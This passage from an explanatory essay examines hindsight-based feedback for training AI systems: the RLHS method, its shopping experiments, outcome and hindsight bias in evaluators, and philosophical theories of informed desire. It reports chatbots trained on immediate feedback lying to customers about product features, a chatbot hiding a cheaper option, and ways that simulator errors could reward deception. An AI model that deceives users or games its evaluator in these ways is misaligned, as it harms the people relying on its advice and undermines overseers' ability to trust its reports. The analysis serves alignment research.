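The group's proposed remedy is RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Liang and colleagues justify it by comparing the foresight value and hindsight value introduced earlier. A conversation between a person and an AI ends with the world in some state s, such as "the television has 8K resolution". The person is then in an internal state z, which includes whatever the AI has led them to believe and determines what they do next. Their preferences, θ, fix the reward for everything that follows. EU(s, z; θ) is the total reward to expect, with later rewards discounted, if the world really is in state s and the person acts as someone in state z would. Summing over the possible states gives:

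foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s, z; θ)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × EU(s, z; θ)

Here b(s) is the probability that the person gives to state s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability that the world model gives to it. (The paper calls the second sum the "expected" hindsight value, and uses the plain term for the total reward of one particular course of events.)

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the televisions on offer has 8K. Buying a suitable one is worth 1 to them, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot claims that one television has 8K, and the customer becomes 90% sure of it and buys. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value under an accurate world model is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves without buying and both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth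 under foresight feedback but lower under hindsight feedback. The chatbot's claims still affect the hindsight value by influencing the customer's decision, but with an accurate world model the chatbot gains only when that decision turns out well.

Both formulas use the same θ, so the method assumes that seeing an outcome changes people's beliefs but not their values. But their values may change too. Someone who buys a 4K television and likes the picture may stop caring about 8K. They may have learned that the extra resolution was never going to matter to them, or they may have come to want less. We can't tell which from a higher rating after the purchase.

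Liang and colleagues also prove that the rating gets closer to the full truth as the rater sees more of the consequences. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the unseen ones can change the difference in value between two options by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 when N = 0, about 2.2 when N = 20 and about 0.09 when N = 50. The limit shrinks this quickly because the discount factor gives distant consequences little weight, which may be reasonable for choosing a television but is doubtful for personal advice. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, lists effects such as less regret and better relationships, which can take weeks or longer to appear.

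### Training on simulated outcomes

In RLHS, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A world model then simulates the result, for instance whether the purchased item has the required feature, and an evaluator gives feedback only after that. The chatbots in the experiments were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small by 2026 standards. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the evaluator. It dealt with two rival shops and chose the one whose service it rated more satisfactory. Each chatbot had 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and a further 1,200 scenarios were kept for testing.

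The version of the paper published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026 covers advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each domain has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and every option has a price and eight attributes. Each attribute can be described favourably, described unfavourably or left out, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 descriptions per category.

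In the utility measure described earlier, a suitable purchase has a utility of 1 if the customer doesn't mind the price. If they do, its utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying a $950 model when a $770 one would have been suitable has a utility of 0.81.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it using a separate reward model, as standard RLHF does.

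| Training method | When the evaluator rated | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Simulated hindsight turned a harmful chatbot into a mildly useful one under both training methods. Ratings fell sharply, presumably because an honest chatbot sometimes has to tell customers that the shop doesn't stock what they want. In the last row, the researchers simulated outcomes with the small model they were training instead of the large world model. The simulations were less accurate, but utility stayed above zero.

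### The study with human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) and the other on simulated hindsight (RLHS). In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the RLHF chatbot and ten used the RLHS chatbot. The researchers told participants what the product had to have, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about that feature or about the price, and the chatbot's replies came from a set generated in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The regret rate measures how often they regretted the decision.

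| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Based on the immediate ratings, a developer would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After participants saw the outcome, the RLHF chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's barely changed. Immediate ratings also correlated with true utility among users of the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not detectably among users of the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47). The RLHF chatbot gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the RLHS chatbot in none.

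The differences in the table are large, but the 100 people in each group reacted to prepared replies in only ten scenarios, so the very small p-values are better evidence of how people respond to those replies than of how often each chatbot would mislead customers elsewhere. The participants also evaluated chatbots that had already been trained, and neither chatbot was trained on their hindsight ratings. To justify using simulated raters for training, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Agreement with the majority shows that the simulation resembles a typical customer, but not that it represents people with unusual priorities.

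The researchers set both the requirements and the utility scores. Everyone in a scenario therefore had the same goal and could be wrong only about whether a product met it, which makes the study a good test of whether hindsight feedback removes factual error. It barely tests whether the method preserves personal values, though. A participant who would have been happy with a cheaper 4K television still scored −1 for buying it, and nobody had to use what they bought. A stronger test would let people bring their own priorities, record those priorities before and after the outcome, and check whether the trained AI served the earlier ones.

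### Effects outside the training task

Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping-trained models on unrelated benchmarks to see whether RLHF had taught them to mislead only shoppers. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, contains questions that tend to draw false answers from language models. The researchers measured how often a model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. RLHF lowered this rate from its level before training, and RLHS raised it.

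HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a response contains invented material. On its question-answering part, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after RLHS. The corresponding figures were 58%, 51% and 60% for summaries, and 58%, 57% and 62% for dialogue. Much of RLHS's advantage over RLHF on this benchmark therefore comes from avoiding the loss of accuracy that RLHF caused.

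TrustLLM, a wider set of trustworthiness tests, includes one that measures how closely a model's judgments about acceptable uses of private information match reference judgments. The correlation was 0.615 for the original model, 0.603 after RLHF and 0.664 after RLHS. These gains are modest, and recognising a true statement in a test is easier than telling a customer a truth they would rather not hear. Still, the gains suggest that training on hindsight feedback in one narrow task need not harm truthfulness in others.

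### Outcomes the overseer never sees

Hindsight feedback can correct only the errors that the outcome reveals. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who wrongly turned down a suitable product never found out. Similarly, an overseer who rejected plan A because they overestimated its risk would see plan B turn out as expected and remain satisfied. Comparing two shops helps a little, because a shop that leads to a good purchase will probably be rated above one that leads to none.

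Liang and colleagues report a related failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the RLHS chatbot mentioned only the expensive one and described it as the only option. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so the outcome did not reveal that a cheaper model had them too. The chatbot had been trained with "partial hindsight", which gives the evaluator limited information about the result. "Oracle hindsight" gives the evaluator full information, including about the options the customer passed over. This is easier to provide in a simulation than in real life, where people seldom learn what the rejected option would have been like.

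Chance outcomes also cause a problem when the evaluator chooses between options instead of scoring them. Suppose plan A has a true 30% risk of failure. An evaluator who sees one outcome of each plan will usually prefer plan A when it succeeds (10 against 6) and plan B when plan A fails (−20 against 6). Under the exponential formula used in RLHF, they would choose plan A about 69% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices would put plan A about 0.8 points ahead of plan B. But by the overseer's own values, plan A is worth 1 and plan B is worth 6. The error arises because the comparisons show how often plan A wins but contain little information about how badly it fails. It occurs even if the evaluator is free of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out.

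Numerical ratings would avoid the problem because they would average out to plan A's true value. Showing the evaluator a batch of outcomes in realistic proportions would also avoid it. The problem matters little in the shopping task, where the product's features largely determine the outcome, but it could matter a great deal for medical or financial advice.

An outcome can also reveal that an action was better than it looked. A rater who had seen the rest of AlphaGo's game would not have marked down Move 37. Hindsight feedback restores the reward for strategies that an overseer can't follow, a reward that MONA deliberately withholds. Restoring it is safe only if the outcome shown to the overseer includes any harm that such strategies do.

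### When errors in the simulator reward deception

A simulated outcome may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give the AI no incentive to mislead, because they don't depend on what the AI says. A persuasive chatbot can change a customer's forecast, but it can't change the world model's as long as the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the chatbot's claim that a television has 8K, the world model might well simulate a satisfied owner.

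Even an error that the chatbot can't influence may reward a lie, though. Suppose that a television lacks 8K and that the customer will buy it if the chatbot says it has 8K. Let e be the probability that the world model wrongly reports 8K after the purchase. On the paper's utility scale, the lie scores e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1 on average and the truth scores 0, so the lie scores higher whenever e is above one half. If the world model is wrong 10% of the time at random, the lie averages −0.8, so the truth still scores higher. But if the same 10% of errors all fall on one expensive brand, which the world model always reports as having 8K, lying about that brand scores 1 every time, and reinforcement learning is likely to discover this.

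The result with the small world model shows that RLHS can tolerate some inaccuracy, but not what happens when errors consistently favour certain recommendations. A developer could check for such errors by comparing simulated and real outcomes for each kind of recommendation, especially those that become more common during training.

Leaving the conversation out of the prompt is also impossible for many tasks. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot's words affect the outcome only through the purchase, so the world model's prompt only needs to include what the customer bought. But if an AI writes a recipe, the meal depends on the recipe itself, so the world model has to read it to predict the result. The AI can then gain by writing a recipe that only looks as if it would work.

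Simulated hindsight cannot supply facts that the simulator lacks, either. If the world model is a copy of the chatbot, and the chatbot is sincerely wrong about a product, the simulated outcome will tend to confirm the mistake. Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models become more capable, and say that these models need not be aligned with human goals. More capable models should predict more accurately, but a developer also has to trust the model to report what it predicts.

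### Feedback from later in real life

Using real outcomes would remove the dependence on a simulator, but they are slow to collect, so some studies ask people to imagine the long run instead. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to someone seeking advice, first by what the person would most want to hear then, and again by what would help most in the longer run. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask language models subjective personal questions, suggests that current models may serve immediate preferences better than long-term goals such as independent reasoning. Long-run rankings could correct for impatience, but they are still foresight feedback, so a rater's false beliefs about what will help would affect them too.

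A user's next message is closer to an outcome. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 14,000 real conversations without any ratings. Their method gives the model the user's next message and recalculates the probability of each word in the previous reply. Training then makes a word more likely if its probability rises and less likely if it falls. For example, when a user asks for a bare yes or no and then complains about getting a full sentence, the superfluous words lose probability. Qwen3-8B went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A smaller model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

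Kleine Buening and colleagues call this learning in hindsight, but the hindsight includes only the user's next message. If the user has run some code and reports an error, that message contains a real outcome. But a shopper who has just been falsely told that a television has 8K will say thank you, and the training will reinforce the false claim.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected a second round of ratings after users had had time to act. Their browser extension, BITE, asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then asked again when an email on a similar subject suggested that they might have followed it up. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Participants lowered their rating of trust 32 times and raised it eight times (p = 0.045). They lowered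 their rating of accuracy 20 times and raised it three times, but that change was not statistically significant. The result for trust would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities at once.

The interviews give a better idea of what delay can add. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed help from YouTube and was disappointed by the meal. A third read several papers after discussing a school project and raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy.

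BITE only collects ratings, and nobody trained a model on them. Its email trigger doesn't show that the person acted on the advice. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, and mistakes there may surface sooner than in financial or career advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also had no objective measure of outcomes, so they can't tell whether a lower second rating reflects better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias, in which people overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

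## Does knowing the outcome introduce errors of its own?

Judging an outcome differs from judging the decision that led to it. At its true 30% risk, plan A is worth 1 and plan B is worth 6, so choosing plan A is a mistake even in the 70% of cases where it succeeds. Hindsight feedback makes outcomes easier to judge, but it can make people worse at judging decisions. Outcome bias leads an overseer to mark a decision down for bad luck, and hindsight bias leads them to believe that the bad luck was predictable.

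### Successful and failed surgery

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

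Each student rated both versions at different points in a list of 15 cases. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. But Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after a pilot because it made the decision look difficult, and an outcome may have less influence when the right choice is obvious.

When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated successes significantly higher than failures. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given successes higher ratings on average.

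A student might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed a warning sign. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, turning down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. The outcome of the rejected option also affected ratings. Taking the $200 received an average of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Oracle hindsight, which shows the evaluator what the rejected option would have brought, could therefore bias the evaluator while filling a gap in their knowledge.

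In a further experiment by Baron and Hershey, 41 students also rated the desirability of outcomes, such as living ten more years in pain without an operation. When a physician had decided to operate, these ratings shifted in the direction that made successful operations look wise and fatal ones look foolish. If this is right, knowing one outcome can change how desirable people say another is. But the shift did not appear when the patient had made the decision, or in cases about medical tests, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why.

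### The larger replications

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the bypass case in a survey of 2,058 Americans, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people saw the same versions again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The effect was stable, but the second wave isn't an independent replication.

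The two versions stated different risks, however. The operation had an 8% death rate in the version where it succeeded and a 2% death rate in the version where the man died. The difference of 0.78 therefore combines the effect of the outcome with the effect of the risk. A lower risk makes operating a better decision, so someone who ignored the outcome should have rated the decision higher in the version where the man died. People rated it lower, which suggests that the outcome had a larger effect than 0.78. But a death is also more surprising at 2% than at 8%, so some people may have inferred that the physician had overlooked something. The survey is good evidence that outcomes influence ratings, but its estimate of the size of that influence is unreliable.

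*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered online replication with 692 people of Baron and Hershey's first experiment, supports the finding that a decision's outcome affects how people judge its quality. Each person saw only one version, which removed the problem of students repeating earlier answers.

### How an outcome changes the remembered risk

Outcome bias can occur even when everyone knows the probabilities. When people must estimate the probabilities themselves, knowing the outcome can distort their estimates too. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only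 the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different outcome for each group.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% probability on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reports of a Gurkha victory raised students' estimates of that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. All 24 reports in the experiment raised the estimated probability of the reported outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reports also changed which facts seemed important to students. Those who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats.

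Some of this could be reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledged, because the result of a war is evidence of the two sides' strength. He therefore asked another group to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. A third group guessed the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. Both differences were errors, because the correct answer in these two experiments was whatever the uninformed students said.

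Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

In the running example, suppose an overseer would correctly estimate plan A's risk at 30% without knowing the outcome, and that knowing it shifts the estimate by 11 points, to 41% after an accident or 19% after a success. These errors don't cancel, because successes are more common. The average estimate is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 41% = 25.6%, which is too low. Hindsight bias can therefore make an overseer judge each accident too harshly while underestimating the overall risk. The average would be correct only if accidents shifted the estimate 7/3 times as far as successes did. Fischhoff did find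 that unlikely outcomes had a greater effect.

### Language models as judges

In RLHS, a language model plays the evaluator, so human biases matter less if the model does not share them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin et al., 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions and found each bias in at least some of the models, all of which are now old.

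Toubia and colleagues tried the bypass case on simulated versions of their participants, giving GPT-4.1-mini each person's other survey answers and asking it to respond as that person. The simulated people all approved of the operation, and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure. Because the risks were unequal, an unbiased judge should have rated the operation with the 2% risk higher, unless their ratings were already near the top of the scale. The similar ratings are therefore not clear evidence that the simulated people were free of outcome bias. They may have been too favourable to medicine for any difference to show, or a small outcome bias may have offset the difference in risk. In either case, the simulation failed to predict how real people would rate the decision.

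Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, examined hindsight bias in newer models. The test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked for the probability of an outcome in four ways:

- a forecast, with no information about what happened;
- a reconstructed forecast, after the model learned the outcome, with an instruction to set it aside;
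- the same reconstruction without that instruction;
- the original question again, after the model learned the outcome, so that the right answer was 100%.

Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so it could not look up its earlier forecast. Hindsight bias like that of humans would make the reconstructed forecasts too high. In the four set-ups that Jhang tested for this (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort), the reconstructed forecasts were slightly too low on average. Jhang does not identify a cause. The models might have overcorrected, or they might have seen the situations in training, since the collection is public.

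Removing the instruction raised the reconstructed estimates by 3.93 points in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points in Gemini at high effort. Both increases were smaller than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and Gemini's estimates stayed below its original forecasts. So these models seem much better than Fischhoff's students at setting an outcome aside, at least in simple situations. But the study measured probability estimates, not judgments of whether someone had decided well, and a model could reconstruct an 8% risk perfectly and still condemn the surgeon whose patient died.

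The fourth question tests whether a model accepts the outcome, which an evaluator in RLHS has to do. On this question, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one increased the error by about 10 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and reduced it by about 4 points in Sonnet 5.5.

### One outcome per comparison

An evaluator without either bias can still mislead a reward model if each comparison shows only one outcome of each plan. If the evaluator always picks the better outcome, plan A wins the 70% of comparisons in which it succeeds, so the reward model ranks it above plan B.

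If s is the chance of the side effect, plan A's fitted lead under the exponential formula is ln((1 − s)/s), which is about 0.85 points at a risk of 30%. This expression doesn't include the harm the side effect does, so an accident worth −2,000 would lower plan A's expected value to −593 but leave its fitted lead at 0.85. More comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Plan A wins most comparisons whenever s is below 50%, but it is the better plan only when s is below about 13%, so the method picks the wrong plan for every risk in between.

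The same arithmetic penalises plans with a small chance of a large benefit. A plan with a 30% chance of yielding 100 and a 70% chance of yielding nothing has an expected value of 30, but it would lose to plan B in 70% of comparisons.

Numerical ratings of the outcomes avoid this, but individual ratings of plan A vary so much that it takes about 30 of them before the average is likely to be clearly below 6.

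Averaging also removes much of the harm from outcome bias. Suppose an overseer rates each decision halfway between the plan's expected value and the value of what happened. If they know the 30% risk, they give plan A 5.5 after a success and −9.5 after an accident. Each rating is unfair, but the average is still 1. If they wrongly believe the risk is 5%, their ratings are 9.25 and −5.75, with an average of 4.75. Without the bias they would have rated plan A 8.5 every time and preferred it to plan B, so the bias partly corrects their factual error. This result depends on the overseer seeing each outcome about as often as it really occurs, and on the bias raising ratings after good luck as strongly as it lowers them after bad luck.

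### Testing the remedies

The simplest change is to show the evaluator several outcomes of each plan. The table assumes that the evaluator picks the plan with the better average in each comparison.

| Outcomes shown per plan | Comparisons that plan A wins | Plan ahead in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | A, by 0.85 |
| 5 | 17% | B, by 1.6 |
| 10 | 15% | B, by 1.7 |
| 20 | 4% | B, by 3.3 |

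Five outcomes are enough to put plan B ahead, but the size of its lead depends on how many outcomes are shown, so it doesn't measure the difference in value. Rare disasters are harder to catch this way. If an accident occurs in one of every thousand outcomes on average, about 90% of batches of 100 outcomes will not include one.

A distribution of outcomes shown to the overseer, such as "70% success, 30% side effect", can explicitly include rare disasters. Someone has to know the probabilities, so this amounts to belief substitution in which the overseer does the final weighing, and people may weigh small probabilities badly. The display also shouldn't reveal which outcome occurred, because the students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the exact odds and still let the result sway them.

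Alternatively, evaluators can rate how good a success, an accident and plan B's result are, and the developer can base the decision on the average of these ratings, weighted by the real frequencies. Nobody then has to judge anyone's foresight. But if the evaluators compare outcomes instead of giving numbers, large differences in value become almost impossible to measure. Under the exponential formula, someone who values plan B's result at 6 and the accident at −20 would prefer the accident about once in 200 billion comparisons, so no realistic data set could distinguish −20 from −200. To measure how bad the accident is, the developer would need numerical ratings, intermediate outcomes or gambles.

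Some tasks do require a verdict on the decision itself, such as when a developer wants to know whether an AI took a reasonable risk. In those cases, it is safest to hide the outcome from whoever gives the verdict. Asking people to disregard the outcome removed little of its effect in Fischhoff's experiments, and asking them to recall what they thought before is no better. In a 1972 study he describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later recalled their predictions, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Developers should therefore record forecasts in advance.

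If the outcome is hidden, the overseer is back to giving ordinary foresight feedback, with all their factual errors. A developer can instead divide the work, so that one person sees the outcomes and judges how good they are, while another judges the decision using the information available at the time and a good forecast of the risks. This division is easy to arrange when a language model does the judging, because a model in a fresh conversation doesn't know the outcome unless it learned of it in training.

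### When an outcome is evidence

Hiding outcomes can also discard useful information. Baron and Hershey note that a judge may reasonably think less of a decision after a bad result if the decision maker knew things the judge does not. They add that judging by results is most useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An AI that gains from approval has such a motive, so its account of the risks may be the least reliable part of the record.

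Outcomes can also improve forecasts of similar actions. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is careful, with a 5% risk of a side effect each time, and a 10% chance that it is clumsy, with a 55% risk. The overall risk is 10%, so plan A scores 7 and beats plan B. Then a side effect occurs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is clumsy rises from 10% to 55%, and the risk next time rises to 32.5%. Plan A now scores 0.25, and the overseer is right to switch to plan B after a single side effect. If they had been certain that the risk was 10% every time, the side effect would not have changed their forecast.

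In both cases the values should stay the same. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome reveals nothing about the decision maker's utilities, and if an accident turns out as the overseer imagined, they have no new reason to change their own values. A developer can distinguish legitimate learning from outcome bias by asking the overseer separately how bad the accident was and how likely another one is. The developer can then check the second answer against what happens next.

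## What would the overseer approve of if they were better informed?

Hindsight feedback has to wait for an outcome, which can then bias the judgment. A developer can instead ask for informed approval, meaning what the overseer would have approved of at the time of the decision if they had known more. This question can have an answer even if nobody gives the overseer the information. One version, from Christiano, uses the approval of an imagined overseer, Hugh, who considers each action at length. Any version has to specify what the overseer would learn and how, because information can change what people want as well as what they expect.

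### Updating and exposure

An overseer who believes a forecast that plan A's side effect has a 30% chance of occurring turns against the plan only because they have updated that probability. They still value the side effect at −20.

Suppose the developer takes the overseer to a workshop that had the same accident last year. The overseer sees the wreckage, talks to the people who worked there, and afterwards values the side effect at −80. They still give it a 5% chance, but plan A's score falls to 5.5, below plan B's. Like the alarming presentation described earlier, the visit changed their values without correcting their factual error.

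Only updating is purely a correction of fact. Exposure may also correct facts, and it can be hard to tell how much of its effect comes from those corrections. The overseer may have learned at the workshop that such accidents injure people more often than they had thought, in which case the old −20 was based partly on a bad prediction. To check, a developer could ask them, before and after the visit, to value two fully described accidents, one that only breaks equipment and one that also injures a worker. If both values stay the same, the visit corrected a belief about how common injuries are. If the values change, the overseer has either come to care more about injuries or understood for the first time what an injury involves, and it isn't obvious that these are different.

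*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models a person using an AI system, with beliefs and preferences as separate variables. Both change over time and can respond to what the AI does and how it presents information. The distinction is clear in the model but not easy to measure, because neither variable is directly observable.

### Philosophical accounts of informed desire

Philosophers have long used informed desires to explain what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) illustrates the appeal of this approach with two examples. His desire to see a man hanged would vanish if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. His desire to leave philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases, the information seems to improve his desires. Both are cases of updating, since he need not change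 his views on punishment or money.

Henry Sidgwick set out an early version of the idea in *The Methods of Ethics*. Roughly, a person's good is what they would desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course of action open to them. Foresight requires correct predictions, but fully imagining the consequences is a kind of exposure to them.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant available information, repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt counts any desire that survives this as rational, so he doesn't reject any value for its content. That should reassure someone who wants to keep an overseer's values as they are. But the procedure is meant to weaken or remove some desires, and it does this through repetition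 and vividness as well as facts.

In Peter Railton's version, someone's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed about themselves and their circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. What the informed self would want for itself doesn't count directly. For example, a fully informed overseer would have no reason to pay for a safety inspection, because they would already know the result, but they might well want the actual overseer to pay for one. A developer who simulated an all-knowing overseer and asked what that overseer wanted for themselves would wrongly conclude that the inspection wasn't worth paying for.

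Full-information accounts describe what is good for a person, but an overseer may approve of a plan that disadvantages them because it helps other people. Supporters of these accounts have usually accepted that some informed desires have nothing to do with one's own good. The developer can therefore use the idea of an informed desire without deciding whether satisfying it makes the overseer better off.

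### Presentation, possible lives and authority

Velleman (1988) objects in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that the procedure's result depends on how it presents the facts. Someone who reads accident statistics and someone who watches footage of the same accidents may end up with different desires, and the facts alone don't determine which presentation is right. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when the description gave the chance of surviving than when it gave the chance of dying, although both descriptions implied the same probabilities.

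A briefing can contain only true statements and still influence an overseer's values. The developer can present the briefing in several ways and see whether the overseer's verdict changes. The choice of presentation matters little if the verdict stays the same. But if it changes, calling one of the verdicts "the informed one" means choosing between values, which the developer should probably leave to the overseer.

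Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995) doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare all the lives a person might lead, the adviser would need to know all of them at once, including what each is like to live. But some lives are what they are partly because the person living them hasn't known the others. An adviser who knows thousands of other lives can't experience village life as it feels to a contented villager who has never considered leaving. If the adviser lived each life in turn and then forgot it, they couldn't compare the lives, and if they remembered them all, they would no longer have the villager's outlook. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's related worry that the limits these accounts remove help shape people's capacity to value things.

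Some philosophers also question why anyone should defer to such an adviser. Loeb thinks the fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motivations, even those on the person's behalf, could bear on that person's good. Rosati argues that the person may not recognise the adviser's judgments as authoritative. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about. A developer who simulated an overseer with every relevant fact and experience could therefore end up preserving someone else's values.

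Railton already gives part of the reply by asking what the adviser wants for the actual person, and Sobel himself grants that this avoids confusing the interests of the two. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivations, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be, since someone's ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can count among their motivations. If so, a developer should ask overseers what they would like to care about as well as what they care about now, because information might bring them closer to an ideal they already hold.

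A more modest reply is to require less than full information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, rejects theories based on the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, but defends theories based on the preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgment. The amount of information required can then vary with the person and the choice.

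This seems right for most approval judgments. To judge plan A, the overseer needs a few facts about fragility and the AI's skill, and doesn't have to imagine every life they might lead. The objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb are stronger when an AI's actions would affect what sort of life people lead, because judging those actions might require experiences that would change the overseer.

A developer who stops short of full information must decide how much is enough. Critics quoted by Fumagalli say that nobody can settle this without making value judgments, and that even "complete information" is inescapably normative. Some theorists include such judgments openly. John Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Excluding them may be good policy, but it doesn't correct a factual error. Values can also be presented as information. For example, an overseer who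 accepts a briefing's statement that plan A is reckless has adopted someone else's value judgment.

Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the informed self could reasonably want the actual person to have only desires that the person could rationally come to have. The advice therefore can't go beyond what the informed self could reliably convey. This limit is awkward for a theory of well-being, since what is good for people shouldn't depend on how well they take advice. It has some appeal as a rule for informed approval, because overseers could check the reasons for any judgment that a developer attributed to them. But it would exclude actions like Move 37 if nobody could explain them in time.

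### A Bayesian version

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, avoid most of these difficulties by considering only updating. In their framework, a person has a fixed utility function and chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility. Information changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Once the person has seen a piece of information, its value to them is:

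value = expected utility of the new choice − expected utility of the old choice − price

The overseer recalculates the expected utility of both plans with their new probabilities. If a forecast raises their estimate of the side effect's probability from 5% to 30%, they switch from plan A, which now has an expected utility of 1, to plan B, which has 6, and gain 5. A forecast of 12% would gain them nothing, because they would keep plan A.

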